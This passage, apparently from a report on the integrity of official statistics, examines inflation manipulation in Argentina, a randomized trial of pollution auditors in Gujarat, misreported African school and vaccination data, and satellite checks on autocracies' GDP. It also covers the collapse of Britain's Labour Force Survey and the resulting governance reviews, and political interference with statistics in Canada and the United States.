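Argentina had issued bonds linked to inflation, so a lower official rate reduced what the state owed. Suppose an investor holds a bond with a principal of 1,000 pesos that rises with the price index. If the index should rise by 20.14% a year but the government reports 8.38%, the share of the principal lost after *t* years is

1 − (1.0838 / 1.2014)^*t*.

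| Years held | Principal at the online rate | Principal at the official rate | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,201 pesos | 1,084 pesos | 9.8% |
| 3 | 1,734 pesos | 1,273 pesos | 26.6% |
| 5 | 2,503 pesos | 1,495 pesos | 40.3% |

Interest calculated on the reduced principal would shrink by the same proportion. These figures are approximate because the online index covers food, drink and household goods, just under half of the official basket, and because the five-year row assumes the average rates continued.

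The government gained less than the table suggests. According to Cavallo and colleagues, its own pension funds held most of these bonds, so the saving came largely at their expense. The price of the bonds soon fell as investors took the manipulation into account, and the state had to pay much more to borrow, including 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela in 2008. Cavallo doubted that saving on the bonds was the main motive. He thought the government had more likely wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit to lying. If so, the small model of bias given earlier is incomplete. It treats each figure as a separate decision, but a producer that has published one false price index must either falsify the next one too or explain a sudden jump.

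### How Argentines read figures they distrusted

In surveys, households' inflation expectations moved away from the official rate and towards the unofficial ones soon after the takeover. People might have been ignoring INDEC altogether or correcting its figures for suspected bias. Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia designed an experiment to find out which.

In December 2012, the researchers added a message to an online opinion poll with a final sample of 3,138. The message gave an annual inflation rate of about 10%, 20% or 30% and attributed it to either an official or an unofficial indicator. A control group saw no message. All the figures were real. INDEC's consumer price index was rising at about 10% a year, its broader measure of prices across the economy at about 20%, and its wage series, which economists used as a rough guide to inflation, at about 30%. Unofficial sources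 covered the same range. The table shows respondents' average estimates of past inflation after this step. The control group's average was 28.3%.

| Rate in the message | Official source | Unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.5% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

A higher official rate led respondents to give a higher answer, but they did not take official figures at face value. An official 10% had almost the same effect as an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30%. This is what one would expect if respondents added about 10 points, roughly the true size of the bias, to official figures.

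There are good reasons for caution about this result. About 61% of the sample had completed college or similar education, compared with 16% of the population, and a far smaller share had voted for the president. The researchers report similar results after reweighting the sample to match the country. Respondents may also have repeated a number simply because they had just read it, and an earlier experiment by the same researchers suggested that only about half of such reactions reflect real learning. Such repetition would exaggerate the effect of every message, but it doesn't easily explain why the same number had a different effect when it came from the government.

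Argentines could correct the official inflation rate because they had other figures to compare it with and newspapers discussed it constantly. Few statistics get so much attention. A reader who suspects a hospital waiting-time figure usually has no other estimate and doesn't know how much to add to it.

Distrust may also have spread to figures that had not been manipulated. When the researchers raised the rate in the unofficial message from 10% to 20%, beliefs rose by 2.5 points, but going from 20% to 30% raised them by 5.9. The researchers suggest that people who had learned to suspect low figures discounted them regardless of who published them, though without data from before 2007 they could not test this. Similarly, outside the experiment, unofficial inflation fell by 5 points between December 2012 and July 2013, while households' expectations rose by 1. The government had wanted people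 to expect lower inflation, but its manipulation may have made that harder to achieve.

### Auditors whom polluters chose and paid

The Argentine evidence comes from one country where many things changed at once. A trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, is stronger evidence about cause because researchers decided at random which environmental auditors would have a stake in their readings of air and water pollution.

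From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. On paper, there were two safeguards. An auditing firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for filing false reports.

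Audit prices suggested that some auditors were not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Auditors could expect to gain business from a reputation for leniency and to lose a client if they reported violations.

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

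| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid a fee it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on readings | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

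The repeat visits, or back-checks, measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second reading in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors put 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors still shaded some readings, since 39% of their particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

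Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories they had been assigned than at the others. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest auditors, and incentives apparently mattered more than character. This is encouraging for anyone designing an institution, because it suggests that ordinary people will report more truthfully if nobody pays them to misreport.

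Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and giving the most extreme readings less weight reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of factories within the limits did not change significantly. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for them.

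The trial is hard to apply to other fields mainly because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment reduced the auditor's gain from bias, while back-checks made detection more likely. The trial can't show which of these mattered more, so it doesn't test whether reducing the gain is the better choice, as the model suggests. Two findings hint at the effects of individual reforms. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, although no control group received the other reforms without it. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system.

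Duflo and colleagues reply that the parts would not work well alone. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite occasional checks. If nobody checked the audits, an assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. This reasoning is persuasive and suggests that checking measurers' work complements separating them from those they measure.

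Money raised for the study funded the central pool. A permanent scheme would need another source, and whoever controlled it might gain influence over the auditors. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### School and vaccination records in Africa

In Gujarat the false figures deceived the government. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared the administrative records of African clinics and schools with household surveys. They found cases in which governments were deceived in this way, but also cases in which governments themselves appeared to be misreporting.

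One example of misreporting by governments comes from a foreign aid programme that rewarded higher reported vaccination rates. The measure was the share of children who had received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, summarised the result as a 5% overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. The analysis built on a 2008 study by other researchers, so the finding did not depend on a single team.

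Official records exaggerated school enrolment in 15 of the 21 countries examined, according to Quartz's *The infrastructure Africa really needs is better data reporting*. In Kenya, the government abolished primary school fees and instead paid schools a grant for each pupil, so a school that recorded more pupils received more money. According to a commentary in Humanity Journal, administrative records then showed a rapid increase in enrolment, but survey estimates did not rise as fast. Making the national statistical office independent of ministers would not have solved this problem, because the schools were giving the ministry false numbers. The British police had a similar influence over recorded crime.

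Surveys also contain errors, which is the best argument against treating them as the truth. A parent may not remember which vaccines a child has had. Officials may also get a coverage rate wrong without cheating, by dividing the number of doses by an outdated estimate of the number of children. Sandefur and Glassman can answer that such faults should have been present all along, whereas the gap in the school figures widened after the funding rules changed. This reply is good but incomplete, because abolishing fees could also have encouraged parents to register children who then seldom attended. A school could honestly count such a child as enrolled while a survey did not.

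The comparison therefore shows more reliably that an incentive and a gap appeared together than how much of the gap came from dishonesty. The Center for Global Development also blamed inadequate and irregular funding of statistical agencies, which produces errors even when nobody gains from them.

### Growth figures and satellite images

Many countries have no independent survey of economic output to compare with the official one. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, used satellite images of the earth at night. People generally use more light as an economy grows, and a government can falsify a growth rate more easily than the brightness of its cities.

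Martínez compared growth in night-time light with growth in reported GDP in democracies and autocracies. If a 10% increase in light goes with a 3% increase in reported GDP in democracies but a 4% increase in autocracies, then either autocracies produce more for each extra unit of light or they are overstating their growth by a third. He found that reported GDP rose more for a given increase in light in less free countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy with true growth of 2% would report 2.7%.

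The strongest objection is that light and output may not be related in the same way in autocracies and democracies. An autocracy that exports oil may grow without lighting many more streets, and a country moving from farming to industry may behave differently from a service economy. Martínez tested many such differences, and none explained the result. He also found that the gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints on doing so, a pattern that any innocent explanation would also have to account for.

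The 35% is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular country lied. Autocracies also differ from democracies in their courts, newspapers and elections, so the study can't isolate the effect of an independent statistical office. Satellite data also can't show whether the exaggeration began with a president or with local officials who wanted to please the president.

### Signs of manipulation within the figures

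Reported figures can sometimes raise suspicion without a second measurement. The Gujarat reports were suspicious even before the back-checks because so many readings fell just below the legal limit. Factories could have produced the same pattern by cleaning their smoke only as much as the law required, but the researchers used the back-checks to rule this out.

Another test compares related series from the same office, because a government that falsifies one statistic must either falsify the related ones or leave them inconsistent. INDEC's consumer price index and its GDP deflator, the price measure it used to calculate real growth, had moved together until 2006, but after 2007 the deflator rose much faster. According to Cavallo, this was because a deflator as low as the consumer index would have implied growth of more than 10% a year for several years, which nobody would have believed, and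 because few members of the public noticed the deflator.

Researchers also compare the digits in reported figures with Benford's law. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, the first digit is *d* with a probability of log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the digits more evenly. Cavallo and colleagues cite work by Bernhard Rauch and others, who found that Greece's figures departed further from the law than those of other euro countries, and by Tomasz Michalski and Gilles Stoltz, who used such regularities to argue that countries manipulate economic data systematically.

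The Greek result is less impressive than it sounds, because it appeared in 2011, when everyone already knew the deficit figures were false. Unmanipulated data can also deviate from Benford's law if they cover a narrow range or if accounting rules favour certain amounts. And some manipulation would pass the test, because multiplying every number by the same factor leaves the expected pattern of first digits unchanged. If INDEC was reporting about a third of true inflation, as Cavallo suspected, a digit test would have revealed little. Digit tests are easy to run and may help an inspector decide where to look, but they are weak evidence on their own.

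### The missing test of a statistics regulator

None of these studies compares a producer that has a separate statistics regulator with one that doesn't. Argentina's experience supports protecting chief statisticians from dismissal, but the country had no such regulator before or after 2007. The African surveys and the satellites supplied rival measurements, which is a different remedy from a separate regulator. Gujarat's pollution regulator supervised factories under both the old system and the new one.

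In the trial, the engineering colleges that carried out the back-checks had the role closest to that of a statistics regulator. But they repeated the measurements, which assessors at Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation do not do, so the results may not apply to those assessors.

The IMF's censure of Argentina was closer to a regulator's public reprimand. The government introduced a new index within a year, so the criticism may have had some effect, but that index soon diverged from private estimates too, and the lasting change came after an election. The record of Britain's regulator is more direct evidence of what a regulator can achieve.

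## British labour statistics fail despite a separate regulator, 2020 to 2026

On 17 October 2023 the ONS published its monthly labour market figures without an unemployment rate because too few people had answered the Labour Force Survey for its statisticians to trust the result. The survey's estimates were still accredited by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), even though the OSR had been concerned about response to the survey since 2020. Britain went without a survey-based unemployment rate for four months despite having a standing statistics regulator, which Argentina and Greece lacked when their figures went wrong.

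### How the survey lost its respondents

The ONS picks addresses at random and questions each household in five successive quarters. Before the pandemic, interviewers usually made the first visit in person. These visits stopped in March 2020, and recruiting people by letter and telephone proved harder. The response rate had already been falling for years. Nearly half of the households approached took part in 2013, but only about 17% did in July to September 2023.

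If the ONS approaches the same number of addresses, a fall in the response rate from 48% to 17% cuts the number of replies by almost two thirds and widens the margin of error by about 68%. The estimated unemployment rate then varies more from month to month, but it isn't pushed in one direction. The problem is worse if the people who stop answering differ from those who carry on. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 750 have jobs. If half of each group answers, the survey counts 375 employed people and 125 others, and correctly puts employment at 75%. If response falls to 16% among employed people and 20% among the rest, it counts 120 and 50, and puts employment at 70.6%, even though nobody has lost a job. When response recovers, the survey will show a rise in employment that didn't happen either.

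Statisticians correct for some of this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, such as young men. But if employed young men are harder to reach than unemployed ones, weighting won't fix the problem, because it relies on the young men who answered being typical. In September 2026 the ONS published early research on a better correction. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes how the ONS linked survey records to payroll tax data to find out whether people with jobs were answering more or less often than others. McKeown and Ayoubkhani say the method needs further work before the ONS can decide whether to use it in official figures. Payroll data show who has an employer, but not whether someone without one is looking for work, so they can improve the employment estimate more than the unemployment rate.

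In October 2023 the ONS had no such correction, so a week after the missing release it published substitute estimates. It took the last survey estimates it trusted and adjusted them in line with other data. If the survey had put employment at 33 million and the number of people on payrolls then rose by 0.2%, the new estimate was 33.07 million. For unemployment it used the Claimant Count. The headline unemployment rate therefore temporarily depended on a series that ministers can change by altering benefit rules, though there is no sign that anyone exploited this.

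The survey's estimates returned in February 2024, labelled "official statistics in development". By then the ONS had enlarged the sample and resumed interviews in people's homes. Recovery was slow because households stay in the survey for several quarters. According to ABC Money's *13.9% of UK households have nobody in work, ONS figures show* (2026), changes to collection and sampling that began in January 2024 had their full effect only in the estimates for January to March 2025, when the last of the old households had left. Some of the damage is permanent, since there are no household estimates for July to September 2023.

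Users still have trouble with the figures. Curtis (2026), in *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, points out that in November 2026 official unemployment fell to 4.6% while the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits rose and payrolls shrank by 32,000 over the same three months. Curtis, a Labour MP who used to run opinion polls, says that ministers are now blamed in some months for rises, and credited in others for falls, that may not have happened. The problem is more practical for the Bank of England, which sets interest rates partly on its view of how many people are available to work.

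The ONS was preparing a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, which asks people to answer online first and uses interviewers to follow up. The ONS planned to switch to it in March 2024, postponed that to September 2024, and later that year warned that the switch might not happen until 2027. One difficulty was that many households did not finish the long online questionnaire. In November 2026 the headline rate still came from the old survey.

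### What each body knew and did

The parliamentary committee responsible for the UK Statistics Authority, chaired by the Conservative MP Simon Hoare, opened an inquiry in April 2025. Beyond the Vote lists four hearings between July and November. Much of what is known about the years before the failure comes from these hearings and from a review that the authority and the Cabinet Office jointly commissioned from Sir Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant.

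| Date | Body | What it knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | ONS | Stops home interviews because of the pandemic |
| March 2020 | OSR | Has concerns about response rates |
| 2021 | OSR | Writes to the ONS |
| 2022–23 | ONS | Cuts survey budgets during the year |
| March 2023 | ONS | Has a report on its own culture, "Labyrinth", which the board does not see |
| 2023 | ONS | Ends the extra sample it had added in the pandemic |
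| October 2023 | ONS | Withholds the survey's estimates |
| November 2023 | OSR | Suspends their accreditation |
| April 2025 | OSR | Publishes interim findings on ONS economic statistics as a whole |
| Spring 2025 | Board and Cabinet Office | Commission the Devereux review |
| June 2025 | ONS | Acknowledges the quality problems and publishes a recovery plan |
| August 2026 | ONS | Tells the OSR that it will not seek to have the old survey accredited again |

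Beyond the Vote mentions the OSR's early concerns in its summary of one of the hearings. The OSR had noticed the right problem more than three years before the collapse, which counts in its favour. But the survey kept its accreditation throughout that time. The OSR suspended the accreditation only after the ONS had decided that the figures were unfit to publish, which was too late to help readers who relied on it.

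The table's entries before 2025 hardly mention the board. Sir Robert Chote, who then chaired it, told MPs that papers from the ONS had lacked candour, according to the same summary. Beyond the Vote's account of another hearing adds that responsibility for the new survey was so dispersed that problems built up unchecked. Chote's explanation is plausible, because a board that meets every month or two depends on what executives choose to show it. But it is only a partial defence. The board also supervised the OSR, which had written to the ONS in 2021, and the fall in response was well known. Devereux also records that board members had expressed various concerns, which suggests that they knew enough to ask for more information.

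### Why the ONS let the survey decline

The *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025* traces the failure to a budgeting mistake. The ONS had underspent in 2021–22, and to avoid doing so again, its leaders let some teams spend faster in 2022–23 than their budgets allowed. Those teams spent so much that the ONS had to make cuts during the year across the whole organisation, including the household surveys, which had not been allowed to overspend. The survey field force was still short of money the following year, so the ONS removed the extra sample known as the "COVID boost", and the survey failed almost at once.

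The boost probably also explains why the decline in response had looked manageable for so long. If the response rate halves while a survey approaches twice as many addresses, the number of interviews stays the same, and anyone who watches only that number will miss the decline. The boost did not correct the bias caused by differences between people who refused and people who took part, and it left the survey dependent on money that the ONS could withdraw.

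Devereux spoke to more than 65 people, mostly senior staff, and met another 150 in groups. He concluded that most of the well-known problems with economic statistics were "the consequence of ONS's own performance". Its leaders had been keen on new methods and on being relevant to political debate, and had neglected the duller work of producing the core figures. In the 2021 spending round they won ring-fenced money for three programmes: £77 million for economic statistics, £140 million for population and migration figures (including an earlier programme), and £178 million for the Integrated Data Service, which links data from different departments. The economic statistics programme greatly improved the consumer price figures. The Integrated Data Service had low take-up among government analysts outside the ONS and, when Devereux wrote, a very low ratio of benefits to costs.

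Senior people were also reluctant to hear bad news. Some treated colleagues who gave warnings as lacking accountability, a charge Devereux thought unfounded, and many experienced leaders left. Emma Rourke, who ran the ONS temporarily in 2025, similarly told MPs that staff had sometimes raised problems through well-run exercises and nobody had acted on them, according to Civil Service World's *Interim ONS perm sec acknowledges culture failings*.

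Errors in other statistics support this account. Trade figures were wrong because of a software fault that staff had already reported as a risk. The Producer Price Index, which measures the prices manufacturers charge, was wrong because its code did not match the agreed method, and the old programming language made the mismatch harder to spot. Neither series depends on household surveys, so both should have been unaffected if public reluctance to take part in surveys were the whole explanation.

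Devereux criticises the board only mildly, saying that with hindsight, stronger intervention earlier "might have resulted in the welcome change of direction". The authority and the Cabinet Office, which commissioned him, both had a share in the failure he was investigating. The authority's board supervised the ONS, and the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary was in practice the National Statistician's line manager. Hoare's committee was harsher. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026), which announced the committee's report on 11 September 2026, criticises both bodies for failing to take appropriate action when problems emerged, and describes a "toxic culture" at the senior levels of the ONS.

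### Different reviews, different questions

In March 2024, five months after the suspended release, Lievesley had judged the OSR's operational independence sufficient and found no tangible evidence that it was too close to the ONS. Devereux's findings do not overturn hers. She considered, among much else, whether the regulator was free to criticise, while he examined why the ONS had performed badly, which can happen even when the regulator is free.

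Her test was easy to pass, however, because a regulator that is too close to a producer seldom leaves tangible evidence. It sends a private letter where a more distant regulator would have published one, or waits another quarter before withdrawing a label, and each choice looks reasonable at the time. A better test would compare how long the OSR takes to act against ONS statistics and against those of departments after its first serious concern. If it took much longer with the ONS on problems of similar difficulty, that would be evidence of closeness even if nobody had given an improper instruction.

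The OSR published the interim report of its own systemic review in April 2025. It usually assesses one set of statistics at a time, but this review covered the ONS's economic statistics together. That suited the problem better, because a shortage of interviewers or a neglected business register damages many series at once. The OSR asked the ONS to admit its quality problems openly, and Devereux credits that request for the document published alongside his review, in which the ONS moved money to the core figures. The regulator could therefore get results by pressing in public, but it did so eighteen months after the survey had collapsed, when new leaders were about to take over and had good reason to agree.

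At the hearings, the committee mostly pressed witnesses on why nobody had acted. According to the UK Parliament transcript, it first asked Chote whether the ONS was "in any way aware" of how far its reputation had fallen. He replied that neither the ONS nor the authority underestimated the importance of better core statistics. The single board came up when the Cabinet Office minister Josh Simons and the department's permanent secretary, Catherine Little, gave evidence. In Beyond the Vote's summary of that hearing, the arrangement in which one board oversees both producer and regulator is described as "bizarre".

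Even so, in announcing its report, the committee blamed the board for what it failed to do without mentioning that the board had both jobs. The authority and the Cabinet Office replied on 20 November 2026. According to UK Parliament's *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full* (2026), the authority accepted the findings and the Cabinet Office largely agreed with them. This announcement does not mention the single board either, though both bodies committed to revisiting the leadership structure of the ONS in the coming months, as Lievesley and Devereux had recommended. The government could divide the top job at the ONS in any way and still leave both offices under one board.

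### New leaders under the old Act

Sir Ian Diamond, the National Statistician, retired because of ill health in May 2025, while Devereux was still conducting his review. The job had combined advising on statistics for the whole country with running the ONS as its permanent secretary, the civil service rank of a department's head. Devereux thought few people could do both. He recommended splitting the job, at least for a time, and giving the ONS to someone who had already turned round a large operation, even if that person lacked deep experience of statistics. Chote supported the split in the UK Statistics Authority's *Devereux Review of the Office for National Statistics published*.

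Darren Tierney, a former Cabinet Office official, became permanent secretary that summer. Chote also left the authority in 2025, and Penny Young took over as interim chair. Finding a National Statistician took much longer. According to the minutes of the UK Statistics Authority (2026), the interviews were over by March 2026, and a panel was approving key guidance for government statisticians because the post was empty. Britain went sixteen months without a permanent National Statistician, while there were serious problems with its labour figures. On 8 September the government announced that it had appointed André Loranger, who had run Canada's national statistical office.

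The new structure has a weakness, because Devereux attributes the survey's failure to decisions about money and the National Statistician no longer controls the budget. Beyond the Vote (2025), summarising a letter from Simons and Little, notes that the permanent secretary is now the accounting officer, a role the National Statistician used to hold. Loranger can therefore have the final say on how to weight the survey while Tierney decides how many interviewers it can afford. This may work well if they agree. If they don't, Loranger will have to persuade someone whose expertise lies elsewhere, roughly as survey staff had to before 2023. On the other hand, the survey failed when one person held both jobs, and a manager with no favourite statistical project may be quicker to protect the basic figures.

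The split also leaves the Cabinet Office close to the producer. Devereux explains that, in practice, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary manages the ONS's permanent secretary, with the board contributing its views. The ONS therefore had two supervisors, and each could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with a problem. This arrangement arose from an effort to protect statistics from ministers, but in this case it seems to have weakened supervision while still leaving the department involved in it.

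Devereux wanted the government to use the recovery period to decide whether the law needed changing and, if so, to change it well before the next round of appointments. He was reluctant to conclude that the present system could not work, because it had worked before. If recombining the two jobs proved too hard, he personally favoured making the National Statistician the chair of the authority, who would oversee the regulator and no longer run the ONS. This would depart from the 2007 Act, which keeps the National Statistician out of judgments on ONS figures, and it would make sense only if the new chair played no part in producing those figures.

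None of this is yet before Parliament as a firm proposal. In 2024 the Cabinet Office left any amendment of the Act to the next Parliament, which has sat since that July. Young (2026) told Hoare in February that the board was open to changing its long-term governance but was waiting for his committee's report and for a permanent chair. The announcement of the November replies promises a look at leadership but does not promise a bill. Meanwhile the committee relies on correspondence to supervise. Tierney sends it quarterly progress reports, which the UK Statistics Authority publishes, and the government has agreed to report on the new survey and on data sharing.

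### Would a more separate regulator have prevented the failure?

The case that the OSR was too close to the ONS rests mainly on timing. The OSR had doubts about the survey in 2020 and put them in writing in 2021, but left the accreditation in place until the survey had visibly failed. A regulator that did not share a board with the ONS might have withdrawn the accreditation in 2022, which would have embarrassed the ONS while there was still time to protect the interviewers' budget. Young's letter also passes on encouragement for the OSR to be more direct, which suggests that it had not been direct enough.

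But the delay also has an innocent explanation. Taking the label off the unemployment rate is a serious step, and in 2021 the OSR could reasonably expect response to recover when home visits resumed. It had also acted slowly over police-recorded crime, where police forces were mostly at fault. A general habit of waiting would explain both cases. A fully separate regulator might have had the same habit, since every regulator that relies on producers for information has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

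The OSR's lack of power better explains what happened after the warnings. It could not make the ONS hire interviewers or keep the extra sample. In August 2026 the ONS told the OSR that it would not seek to regain accreditation for the old survey and would concentrate on getting its replacement accredited, which suggests that losing accreditation does little to compel a producer to act. The decision is probably a sensible use of scarce statisticians, but it means that the official unemployment rate may go without accreditation for years, while the Bank and the Treasury keep using it because they have nothing better.

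The regulator could be given the power to require the ONS to reply in public, within a fixed time, stating what it will spend on a statistic at risk or why it accepts the risk. This is a more modest power than control of budgets, which would leave the regulator judging the results of its own decisions. In 2022 the requirement would at least have made someone senior sign a decision that, by Devereux's account, the ONS reached through general cuts without anyone choosing it on its merits.

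The evidence best fits the view that this was mainly a failure of management, which neither kind of separation is designed to fix. Devereux describes no minister pressuring the ONS and no one manipulating the unemployment rate. In the terms of the earlier model, the survey suffered from error rather than bias. The regulator and many ONS staff had detected the problem but could not get the people who controlled the budget to act. Giving the OSR its own board and building would not have changed those people's priorities.

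This view needs two qualifications. First, the ONS's leaders had no stake in the unemployment rate itself, but they did have an interest in appearing successful, and candid papers about a failing survey would have hurt them. An independent regulator exists partly to expose such problems. Second, the ONS's budget came from a policy user, the Treasury, which ring-fenced money for new programmes. An office that has to bid for funds tends to propose what will win them. Devereux fairly blames the ONS for what it asked for, but a chief statistician who could count on steady money for core surveys would have had less need to sell ambitious projects.

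The remaining case for two boards rests more on how much one board can attend to than on the closeness of producer and regulator. The Treasury had argued that a single board would keep statistical expertise and authority in one place. By 2021 that board could hear about the survey from both the producer and the regulator, which should have been the main advantage of the design, but it did not step in forcefully enough. It was responsible for the ONS's performance, for a regulator and for statistics across government. A board responsible only for the ONS might have noticed that a household survey's budget was being used to cover another team's overspending. It might equally have approved the same papers, despite their lack of candour.

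## Political control of statistics in Canada and the United States, 2010 to 2026

In Canada and the United States, politicians have intervened directly in official statistics. They have made a compulsory census form voluntary, dismissed the head of a statistical office and banned a statistical method. They did most of this openly, and the law allowed much of it. By contrast, no minister told the ONS to neglect the Labour Force Survey.

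### Canada's voluntary census form

Through the 2006 census, the law required one in five Canadian households to complete a long form with questions on income, education, work and housing. In June 2010, Stephen Harper's Conservative government replaced it with a voluntary National Household Survey for the 2011 census. Ministers objected to threatening people with a fine or prison for refusing to answer personal questions. To make up for a lower response rate, they planned to send the survey to about a third of households.

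Elected politicians are entitled to decide whether better data justify compelling people to respond, but whether a voluntary survey can provide equally good data is a technical question. Tony Clement, the minister responsible for Statistics Canada, gave the impression that the agency was content with the change to a voluntary survey. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, could not publish his advice because officials' advice to Canadian ministers is confidential. He resigned on 21 July and said publicly that a voluntary survey could not take the place of a mandatory census.

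The results supported his view. Response fell from about 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011. The government had sent out more forms, so the share of all households that answered rose from 19% to about 23%, but the data were worse. As in Britain's Labour Force Survey, a larger sample did not make up for uneven response. Statistics Canada withheld results for 1,128 of 4,567 municipalities and similar areas, even though it had raised the level of non-response it would tolerate from 25% to 50%. Most of these places were small, so local figures suffered more than national ones. Comparisons over time also became unreliable, since an apparent change in a city's poverty rate might only reflect a change in who had answered.

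Justin Trudeau's government made the form mandatory again for 2016, and the response rate rose to about 98%. The rate had fallen when the form became voluntary, so there is little doubt that the changes in the requirement caused both the fall and the recovery.

### What ministers may direct under the 2017 law

Another chief statistician, Wayne Smith, resigned in September 2016. He objected that a central government agency controlled Statistics Canada's computers and could therefore delay its work. In December 2017 Parliament amended the Statistics Act to better protect the office. The chief statistician now decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases, and serves a fixed term that the government can end early only for cause.

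The minister may still direct the chief statistician on statistical programmes, which broadly means what to measure, but the chief statistician can require the direction to be put in writing and made public before acting on it. A direction on methods needs a cabinet order, which the minister must put before both Houses of Parliament.

The new law would not have saved the long form in 2010, because the cabinet still decides the census questions and the Act does not require a long form. The 2010 decision was public but Sheikh's advice stayed hidden, and the new law does not require anyone to publish advice. A published direction would at least make it harder for a minister to suggest that the idea came from the statisticians. Parliament also abolished prison sentences for refusing to answer, which removed the Harper government's best argument against the mandatory form.

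### American agencies inside policy departments

Canada has one main statistical office, while the United States has 16 recognised statistical agencies, nearly all of them inside larger departments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) belongs to the Labor Department. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, belong to the Commerce Department. The agencies' separation from policy users therefore depends on how they operate within their departments. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* describes the BLS as working without direction from its department and relying mostly on career staff.

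The Chief Statistician of the United States coordinates the federal statistical agencies, sets their standards, assesses their budgets and approves their surveys. This official works in the regulatory affairs office of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). The United States has no separate statistics regulator like Britain's, so the body that sets the standards answers to the president, who is also the most powerful policy user of the statistics.

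Four sets of rules matter most.

| Rule | Year | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Policy Directive 3 | 1985 | Agencies release the main economic indicators on a fixed schedule, and officials who see them early keep silent until after publication |
| Statistical Policy Directive 1 | 2014 | Agencies must be relevant and timely, accurate, objective, and careful with confidential data |
| Evidence Act | 2018 | Congress puts these four responsibilities into law and requires other federal agencies to support them |
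| Trust Regulation | 2024 | OMB sets out what statistical agencies and their parent departments must do |

Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chooses how to estimate employment and when to publish. The Labor Department may not alter a BLS press release or require clearance of its content. It must let the bureau allocate its own staff, specify its own computer systems and answer Congress directly about the money it needs. A similar provision on computer systems would have met Wayne Smith's complaint in Canada. Parent departments have until December 2026 to change internal rules that conflict with these requirements, according to the Data Foundation's *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*.

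Nobody outside the executive branch is responsible for enforcing these rules, although inspectors general can investigate particular failures and Congress can ask questions. The rules also do little to protect the head of an agency from dismissal. The law gives the BLS commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and does not list permitted grounds for removal. OMB cited the European Statistics Code of Practice as a related standard, but the United States has no equivalent of the Code's limits on dismissal.

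### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On the morning of 1 August 2025, the BLS reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also put unemployment at 4.2% and cut its earlier estimates of job gains for May and June by a combined 258,000 (Fortune, 2025). The estimate for May fell from 144,000 to 19,000, and the estimate for June fell from 147,000 to 14,000.

Revisions of this kind are routine, though these were unusually large. The BLS asks a large sample of businesses and public bodies how many people they employ, and many answer late. It publishes a first estimate from the replies it has, then revises it in each of the next two months as it receives more replies and recalculates the seasonal adjustment. Once a year it also corrects the series using records that employers file with state unemployment insurance systems, which cover nearly every job.

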